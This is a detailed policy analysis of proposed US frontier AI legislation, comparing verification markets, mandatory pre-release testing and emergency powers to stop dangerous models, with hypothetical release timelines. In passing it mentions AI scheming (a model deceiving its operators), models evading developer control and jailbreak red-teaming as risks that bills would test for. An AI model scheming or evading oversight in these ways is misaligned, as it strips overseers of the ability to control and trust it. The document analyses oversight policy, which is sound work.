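The idea of a market in verification predates the bill. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, has since campaigned for independent verification organizations along these lines.

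Supporters argue that Congress is bad at writing technical tests for a technology that changes every few months. A test fixed in statute might be obsolete before it took effect, and a government agency may struggle to match the salaries AI experts can earn elsewhere. A private verifier can change its methods without waiting for a new regulation, and could lose its licence if it doesn't. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He favours licensing verifiers over "baking detailed technical standards into law".

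This is a good argument for letting methods change, but a weaker one for letting private firms decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress could set that level, or tell an agency to, and still let verifiers choose how to measure risk. The July text's standard, which weighs benefits against risks, is so loose that verifiers would also decide much of the policy.

#### Independence

The first objection is that a developer would choose and pay the firm that judges it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. If there were only five clients, all very large developers, and a verifier worked for two of them, losing one might halve its income. Bogen has pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation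 and has warned, in a paper she co-wrote, that the industry could capture its assessors.

The bill's supporters can reply that the July text already covers much of this. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this as a sign that legislators remember what went wrong in finance.

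Those safeguards address open conflicts of interest better than the ordinary wish to keep a client. Section 4(c) explicitly bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, while section 5 leaves such matters to regulations. Having the government assign verifiers to developers would address the problem more directly, especially if the verifiers were paid from a levy on developers.

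Verifiers also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An engineer who knew the company had hidden a bad test result might therefore stay silent, and even an honest verifier could miss the result.

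#### Capacity

The second objection is that there aren't enough qualified verifiers. Commenting on OpenAI's separate proposal in June, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that the necessary evaluation methods and a certified group of assessors didn't yet exist and would take several years to create. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, whose own bill relies on the National Security Agency, said outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is classified.

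Section 5 partly addresses the first point by delaying the duty. Existing very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The Government Accountability Office would also report on whether there were enough verifiers.

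But the delay could leave the biggest developers without any adequacy assessment for a long time. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed the first verifier six months later, a developer might not have to hire one until two years after enactment. If nobody obtained a licence, the duty would never begin. The duty could also begin too early, because licensing a single small verifier with room for one client would apparently set the deadline for every developer.

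The government could grant security clearances to some of a verifier's staff or test for classified dangers itself. Government testing seems better for weapons, since it would expose fewer secrets. Private verifiers would then examine loss of control, company governance and safeguards that can be assessed without classified knowledge.

#### Immunity from suit

The July text would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that shields makers of emergency medical products such as vaccines. Someone who lost a home or business could not sue the verifier for that loss, even if the verifier had lied.

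The usual defence of verifiers' immunity is that few firms would accept the work without it. A verifier with annual revenue of $50 million couldn't pay for a disaster costing billions, and an insurer might refuse to cover that risk. Fear of lawsuits might also make verifiers write vague reports. Victims could still sue the developer, which would get no immunity from this provision, and the Under Secretary could revoke the verifier's licence.

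This justifies some protection, but probably less than the bill offers. Congress could cap damages for carelessness at a multiple of the verifier's fees, require insurance up to that amount, and exclude deliberate lies from the immunity. A careless verifier would then risk money as well as its licence, but would not face a claim for the whole cost of a catastrophe.

### The hypothetical release under section 5

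The developer with $6 billion in revenue is large enough to need both a compliance auditor and a licensed verifier. On 1 March, the verifier reports that the developer's safeguards are acceptable. The developer releases its new model on 20 April without waiting for another report.

On 4 May, the verifier discovers that customers can remove the safeguards against pathogen misuse by fine-tuning the model, and concludes that its March finding no longer holds. It sends a supplemental report on 11 May and recommends switching off fine-tuning. The company replies on 18 May that it will keep the feature, which is popular, until the next version is ready. On 25 May, the verifier responds that it considers this inadequate, and the company files everything with the Under Secretary on 1 June.

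The company has met every deadline and owes no penalty under section 5. In the summer, the compliance auditor finds that the framework contains no promises about fine-tuning and reports that the company has substantially complied with it.

If the verifier had judged the danger imminent on 4 May, it would have had to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by 7 May. The November revision reportedly allows corrective orders, which might have let an official make the company switch off fine-tuning even without an imminent danger. But if the official had waited for the 1 June filing, customers would already have had the feature for six weeks.

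## Which bills would require testing before release?

The FRONTIER Act would let a private verifier test a model but would not require testing. Two bipartisan proposals would make testing mandatory before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid developers to release a frontier model unless they take part in a government testing programme, but they could lawfully release a model that performed very badly in the tests. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would also require the model to meet safety standards set by the government.

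### The Energy Department's programme

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The programme would offer standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that officials expect in the real world. Outside assessors would also run classified tests where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

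Adverse incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people who design or operate it. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which a red team could hardly measure by attacking a model in a laboratory. The definition of loss of control covers any behaviour contrary to a model's instructions. Read literally, it includes a chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English. Such loose definitions do limited harm in a programme that gathers data, but they couldn't serve as a pass mark because every current model would fail.

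The bill would cover anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It sets no minimum revenue or spending, so it could cover a start-up that heavily modified a very large open model. The duties would begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

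A developer would have two duties under section 4(a). It would have to participate in the programme, and it would have to give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the programme needs. This could include:

- the model's code and weights;
- the data used to train it;
- the software through which people or programs use it; and
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The bill contains no rules on how the department must protect this material.

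Section 4(b) bans deployment by anyone who isn't complying with section 4(a). "Deploy" means giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. A company could therefore use a model internally during testing, even to build its successor. But the definition lacks the FRONTIER Act's exception for outside testers, so sending a model to a private evaluator might count as deploying it.

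The fine for violating either provision is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. That minimum is about 18% of average daily revenue for the hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue over three years, but less than 1% for a company earning $50 billion a year. It is therefore doubtful that the minimum would hurt even the largest companies, as Biometric Update judges. The main threat to a rich company is that a court could impose a higher fine, and the bill gives no guidance on when it should. The bill also doesn't specify which official would bring the case.

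Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might be able to change itself to escape human control. The bill mentions nationalization as one option. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

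### Does a model have to pass?

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not make a model's release depend on its test results. A person may not deploy a model "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", but neither duty in that subsection depends on how the model performs. The rest of the text supports this reading. It sets no pass mark, has no procedure for approving or rejecting a model, and describes the containment measures that the programme would develop as "recommended". Congress would also have little reason to ask the Energy Secretary for advice on licensing requirements if the bill already created a licence.

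Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed". Biometric Update, which reported his statement, also refers to "pre-market approvals" inside the Energy Department, a power the bill doesn't grant.

The best argument for a stricter reading is that the bill never defines "participate". The department might claim that a developer isn't participating if it launches a model before the tests are finished or ignores the recommended containment measures. The argument about timing is fairly strong, since a company that always launched a day before the tests began would defeat the programme. The argument about containment is weak, because following a recommendation is normally optional. Congress could clarify the bill by stating whether the tests must finish before release and how long they may take.

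As drafted, the bill would let the department at least delay a release. A developer that hadn't yet answered a request for training data would be out of compliance and couldn't deploy. Officials could keep sending requests, as long as each was necessary to carry out the programme, but they would have no power to refuse permission at the end.

Section 4 of the bill has no starting date, so it would apply from the day the president signed it, but the programme would not have to exist until 90 days later. Read literally, the bill would ban every covered release until the programme existed, because nobody could participate. A court would probably avoid such an odd result, but a delayed starting date would remove the risk.

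Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, agrees that the department would have no power of regulatory oversight, but calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, because Congress would have to vote for any permanent regime, though an agency's annual reports on how to license AI models would make that vote easier. The post also notes that the bill provides no new funding. Without enough testers, the programme could collect many companies' weights and produce few results.

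Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that also covers child safety and copyright, appears to adopt the Energy Department programme rather than create its own testing mandate. If it keeps the wording of section 4, a developer would again have to take part but would not have to pass. The draft's separate duty of care might still make a company liable for releasing a model after a bad result.

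### The SAFE AI Act

When the sponsors published their outline on 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said the legislation would mandate safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency. It would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy spoke of bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. These descriptions would fit a bill much like the FRONTIER Act.

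As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the discussion draft released about two weeks later is considerably stronger. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Releasing a model that fell short of a binding standard would break the law even if no official had tried to stop the release. The power to block releases would let the Secretary act against a model whose danger the standards did not cover. Standards can have such gaps because the people writing them can only set limits for dangers they have thought of.

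This requires a model to pass testing, but it isn't necessarily a licence. Under a licensing law, a developer needs an official's approval even for a model that meets every standard. Hashim and colleagues use the word "licensing" only for Schiff's MONITOR Act. The practical difference between the two bills depends partly on whether developers would have to wait for slow evaluators.

Testing before internal deployment would fill a gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could require a stated level of human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

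The draft includes liability for unintended actions a model takes against third parties, which would help with harms that the evaluators miss. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough" and that Congress should pair it with reports of harm afterwards, according to Biometric Update. The sponsors' promised incident reporting follows that advice, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no standing incident-reporting system.

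Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, the testing duty would begin around September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay is partly justified, because officials would first have to write the standards and hire people able to work inside the leading companies. The 90 days that Hawley and Blumenthal propose would be much too short to build a good testing programme without new money. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring companies to take the tests as soon as evaluators were available, and to pass them only later.

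### Three designs for a testing mandate

Between them, these bills and several rival proposals would impose three kinds of duty: to test and report the results, to submit to government testing, and to pass a test.

#### A duty to test and report

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed on 16 October, would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation. A bad result would not by itself prohibit a release. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

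This design can start quickly because developers already have testers and access to their own models. But it lets a company with a product to sell decide how hard to look for problems. An outside evaluator may catch a careless test, though perhaps only after the model's release.

Digital Policy Alert's database of regulations lists the June draft from Trahan and Obernolte as having a testing requirement for large developers (*Testing requirement in Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). But the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the government's own model testing programme under the draft was voluntary.

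#### A duty to submit to government testing

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the clearest example of a bill that would require testing before release. OpenAI's June proposal would also require it, by making CAISI's evaluation mandatory. But CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that the proposal never defines "severe risk", a term on which its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend. Without a definition, a developer and CAISI could disagree about what the tests are supposed to find.

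This design gives the government information it may not otherwise have. A president who learned that a model was dangerous could use other powers against it. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, shows how quickly that can happen. Even a duty only to submit could therefore affect releases more than the statute's text suggests.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's recommendations would generally bind a developer, but only if the agency met its deadline.

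#### A duty to pass

The SAFE AI Act and Jayapal's much broader charter framework both have this design. Broadband Breakfast reports that developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. A company's charter would need reapproval every ten years, so a developer could need permission to operate as well as permission to release a product.

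Amodei's outline of 30 November seems to go further than the bill his company was circulating six weeks earlier. Common Dreams reports that the outline includes independent safety tests, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and government authority to block unsafe models. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the companies.

Only a bill that requires models to pass a test before release forces someone to decide how much danger is too much. The pass mark could be the share of attacks that a model's safeguards must withstand, or a dangerous task that the model must be unable to do. If Congress leaves the pass mark to an agency, a later administration could set it so low that every model passes, and developers would then only have to submit their models for testing.

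Under a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, federal evaluations before release would test whether a model can conduct AI research on its own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Evaluators could also ask developers how much of their AI-driven development happens without human review. The bill builds on existing testing agreements between government and industry, so it appears to expand what the tests cover without requiring developers to take part.

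#### The hypothetical release

Suppose the developer with $6 billion in revenue is ready to launch its model, which was trained with 5 x 10^26 operations. Tests show that the model would give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and the company doesn't want to fix the problem. The table assumes each law is fully in effect and covers the company.

| | Test and report: Anthropic's October draft | Submit to government testing: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pass: the SAFE AI Act |
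|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the required tests? | The company, with outside evaluators reviewing it regularly | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Do the tests have to come before internal use? | Not clearly | No | Yes |
| Can the company launch after this result? | Yes, unless a judge stops it | Yes, if it has taken part and handed over what the department requested | No, if the standards cover help with pathogens |
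| What could the government do about a launch? | Ask a judge to halt the model, if the danger is grave and near | Nothing under this bill | Block the release and seek civil penalties |

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would launch the model with a government report describing the danger already in its files. Someone injured by the model would want to use that report in court, but a judge might not let them see it if it were classified.

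### Who should run the tests?

Who should run safety tests has become one of the main disputes in the Senate. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar disagreed on this while negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, according to Stan. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, so the choice of agency also affects which senators would supervise the testing.

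Commerce is the most natural choice to coordinate the tests, because CAISI already works with the leading developers and its remit isn't limited to weapons. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft of the act would have authorized $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal year 2027 to 2029. The draft would also have let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Higher pay would help the centre recruit, since it draws on the same small group of people as the companies it tests. But Commerce also promotes American business, and its leaders might not welcome a finding that stopped an important product. CAISI would also need other agencies' help to test for classified dangers.

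The Energy Department's main advantage is its knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out, so a company can't simply hire physicists to write an answer key for testing its model. Without the key, a tester may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong. Since 2024, Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, which has tested its Claude models for nuclear risks. The department also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which would make it easier to test a large model without relying on the developer's machines.

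Those strengths don't cover everything Hawley and Blumenthal want to measure, because weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of civil liberties or competition. Biometric Update expects both civil-liberties advocates and industry to question the choice of an energy agency. The department also has a possible conflict of interest, because it would be testing models from leading AI companies that are its partners in the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science.

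Biological weapons are a harder case. No law restricts biological knowledge as soon as it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear designs, and much of what an attacker would need is in published papers. Testers need to be experienced virologists who can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Some would also need security clearances, because intelligence and defence agencies hold secret information about past and foreign weapons programmes. The Department of Energy's laboratories, the health agencies and the Department of Homeland Security all have biosecurity researchers, so no single agency is the obvious choice to run the tests.

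The NSA is the obvious candidate to test models for hacking ability. It knows how capable states break into networks, and it could compare a model's abilities with attacks the public has never heard about. The June executive order, the American AI Security Act and Warner's bill all give it a leading role. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so if a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. Foreign customers could also distrust a product that an American spy agency had examined in private.

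Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators, whose independence is the main worry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. This would make evaluators' income depend less on satisfying developers. It would not give evaluators access to nuclear secrets.

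The September paper that Miranda Bogen co-wrote also warns of "regulatory moats", Broadband Breakfast reports. These are rules that established companies can easily afford to follow but that may keep smaller competitors out. The paper also warns that industry proposals aimed at catastrophes may miss harms to civil rights. A tester chosen for its knowledge of weapons would probably miss these harms too.

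Some proposals would divide evaluation among several federal agencies. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared programme for evaluating AI systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, much as laboratories must take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

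Dividing the tests by subject makes sense because no agency knows enough about nuclear physics, virology and hacking to test all three well. But it could leave a developer waiting for five agencies, with no one responsible for the delay. Congress could avoid this by making CAISI the single point of contact. CAISI would send the nuclear questions to the Department of Energy and the hacking tests to the NSA, set a deadline for each, and issue one result. The specialists could keep their answer keys secret and tell CAISI only whether the model had crossed a threshold. The developer would still need at least a few engineers with security clearances, because a company can't easily fix a model if all it knows is that the model failed the nuclear questions.

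## Could the government stop a model without a licensing system?

Congress could let the government stop a dangerous model without making every developer apply for a licence. Developers could then release a model unless an official intervened, instead of having to wait for approval as a licensing law would require.

The difference between a licensing law and a power to block models matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose companies finish 20 models in a year, and testing shows that 14 are acceptable and one is dangerous, but leaves five in doubt. A competent official would allow the 14 and hold back the dangerous one under either system. A licensing law would also keep the five doubtful models off the market because their developers couldn't prove them safe, while a power to block models would let them go on sale because the government couldn't prove them dangerous.

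Officials who have the power to stop a product also have to notice the danger and be willing to act when people already use it. US aviation law gives regulators the power both to approve aircraft and to ground them. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but missed a fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying after a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and grounded the fleet in March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157. A licensing system therefore also needs a power to stop products after approval, though in this case officials used that power late.

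### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could halt a training run, or stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. The power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework or an audit.

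The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the disaster itself could be years away. A model that might help someone make a pathogen in 2029 poses that risk today. On this reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could stop any model with a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe.

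A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", especially in a section about emergencies. Courts sometimes use a term's ordinary meaning to interpret its legal definition, as the Supreme Court did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The narrower reading seems more likely to win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

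The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, its staff must also apply them to the model and attach the results. A Secretary who has published no methods can skip this step, which weakens the incentive to publish them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and so could overrule the government's specialists whether they support the finding or oppose it.

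An order could shut down the whole model, or it could just switch off one feature, forbid one kind of use or cut off certain categories of people until the developer adds specified safeguards. During the dispute over GPT-5.6, Sam Altman said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Section 8 would let the Secretary do this openly, but only during an emergency and with stated reasons.

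### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to respond or fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act immediately and explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and must state the conditions for lifting it.

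A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in the federal rules on suspending government contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than showing that something is probably true. If a court applied that meaning here, the Secretary's burden would be light.

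The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the Secretary has met that burden. The hearing could expose weak evidence, but it isn't an independent check.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and only after making the full written finding and deciding any hearing request. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore stay off the market for years if the Secretary made a new finding about four times a year.

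If the Secretary never decides the hearing request, there can be no final order, and the developer can restore the model after 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Under a licensing law, by contrast, the model would stay unreleased until the government acted.

Under section 8, the Secretary must also lift an order early if the developer meets its conditions or the danger passes, so the Secretary couldn't keep a safe model offline to obtain promises about other models. This would limit bargaining like that in June, after the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. The letter lists promises from Anthropic, including one to work with the government on releases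 of "future models".

De Mooy argues that a proper review process has published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and accountable officials. Section 8 does better on most of these than the June shutdown did, but its threshold is still vague and only final orders must be published. Congress would receive a provisional order within three days, but the public might not learn for six weeks why a product had disappeared.

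### Courts and penalties

A developer generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order expired before then, a court might never review whether the facts justified it. A Secretary could therefore take a product off the market for 45 days, perhaps during an important launch, with little risk of losing a lawsuit.

The bill does let developers bring constitutional claims earlier. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed officials to shut dangerous mines before holding a hearing, partly because operators could get a prompt hearing and judicial review afterwards. A developer could argue that section 8 doesn't guarantee such judicial review.

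Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could review a final order. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit, but the order would remain in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order only for legal error or if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Roughly, the judge would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and explained the decision reasonably. A judge who thought the model was probably safe might still uphold the order. The developer could appeal to the DC Circuit within 30 days.

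Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The hypothetical developer, with average revenue of about $5.5 million a day, would lose money by ignoring an order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to afford the fine. Its executives would have more reason to worry about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

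A company couldn't evade an order by renaming the model or altering it slightly. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the stopped model's outputs.

### Limits on other federal powers

Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. Any other restriction imposed on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it.

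Much would depend on how officials described their reasons. If the law had existed in June 2026, the Commerce Department could have said that its letter to Anthropic was about foreigners' access to hacking tools, not an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could have replied that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the reason. The clause would give officials an incentive to play down a danger, because doing so would let them use export controls without section 8's hearings and deadlines.

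It would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that this bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the department probably couldn't use that power against an imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

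States might keep more freedom to stop a model, because the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials and the July bill's preemption clause covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. California could argue that it may still create the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's experts recommended.

### Anthropic's alternative

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico first reported in October, the government would need a judge's approval to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, DC, for a suspension, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

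The threshold in Anthropic's draft is an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. As reported, Anthropic's draft wouldn't let a judge stop a model for helping someone make a nerve agent, because its list omits chemical weapons.

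An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the thresholds are high and that the law would regulate the company that wrote it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a judge involved, given the June shutdown of its own models. Involving a judge could still be justified, because a Secretary could misuse a power to stop models.

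Getting a judge's approval wouldn't necessarily take long. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, if necessary before hearing from the other side. The orders usually last up to 14 days, and a judge can extend them. But the government would need persuasive evidence on the first day, and a judge with no technical background might refuse an order because the evidence was incomplete.

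Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately for seven days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. This would keep section 8's speed and give developers access to a court much sooner.

### The Senate talks and the duty of care

Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that, as of 11 September, Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and developers to be able to challenge that decision in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government should have.

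Their proposal would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The duty could apply long before a danger became imminent. If courts applied the usual negligence test, a company that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard could be breaking the law even if its safety framework never mentioned that safeguard.

The company might not be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors also lacked the safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply radios.

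The threat of damages is a weak deterrent against a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. The senators were also considering earlier checks, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A developer could still release a model without waiting for approval.

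Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". If Congress didn't define the word or tell an agency to do so, developers would have to learn its meaning through individual disputes.

The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote on the bill would have to wait for the session after the November election. Democrats then won control of both chambers, so Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes him in November as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress". Hashim and colleagues' December count of serious proposals doesn't include a bill from these talks. The September terms therefore suggest what some senators in both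 parties might accept.

### What would the government know?

Section 8 gives the Secretary no power to demand records or test a model. Most of the evidence would have to come from the reports required by other parts of the FRONTIER Act, but those reports leave a serious gap.

Suppose a company's engineers discover that customers can easily get a released model to help with a pathogen, but nobody appears to have done so yet. The company apparently wouldn't have to file an incident report, because the bill doesn't count such a discovery as an incident. The regular risk summaries wouldn't cover it either, because they deal only with internal use. Congress could close this gap by adding newly discovered dangers to the list of incidents.

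An independent verifier might find the problem and refer it to the Secretary, but only very large developers would be required to have one. Members of the public, including employees and outside researchers, could report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the Under Secretary could ignore the reports.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment and see the verifier's supporting materials. This is the closest the bill comes to an investigation, but it sets no deadline for the assessment. CAISI could also test the public version of a model as an ordinary customer, but it would normally need the developer's cooperation to test the model without its safeguards.

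The shortage of evidence would be worst at first. Section 8 has no delayed start date, so the Secretary could issue orders as soon as the bill became law. But the government would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting, and the first report from a verifier might take two years or more. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely heavily on voluntary testing, intelligence and tips.

A power to stop models would therefore work much better alongside mandatory government testing, as in the SAFE AI Act. The auditors discussed in the Senate could also supply some of the missing evidence.

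### A danger discovered ten days after launch

Suppose the developer with $6 billion in revenue launches its model on 1 June. On 11 June, its verifier discovers that customers can bypass the safeguards and get detailed help with a pathogen, and concludes that the risk is imminent. If the Secretary acts quickly and the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day, the timeline could look like this:

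| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 10 | The verifier determines that the risk is imminent |
| 14 June | 13 | The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary, at the 72-hour deadline |
| 16 June | 15 | The Secretary issues a provisional order without warning, and the company cuts off access |
| 26 June | 25 | The company requests a hearing |
| 26 July | 55 | The Secretary upholds the provisional order |
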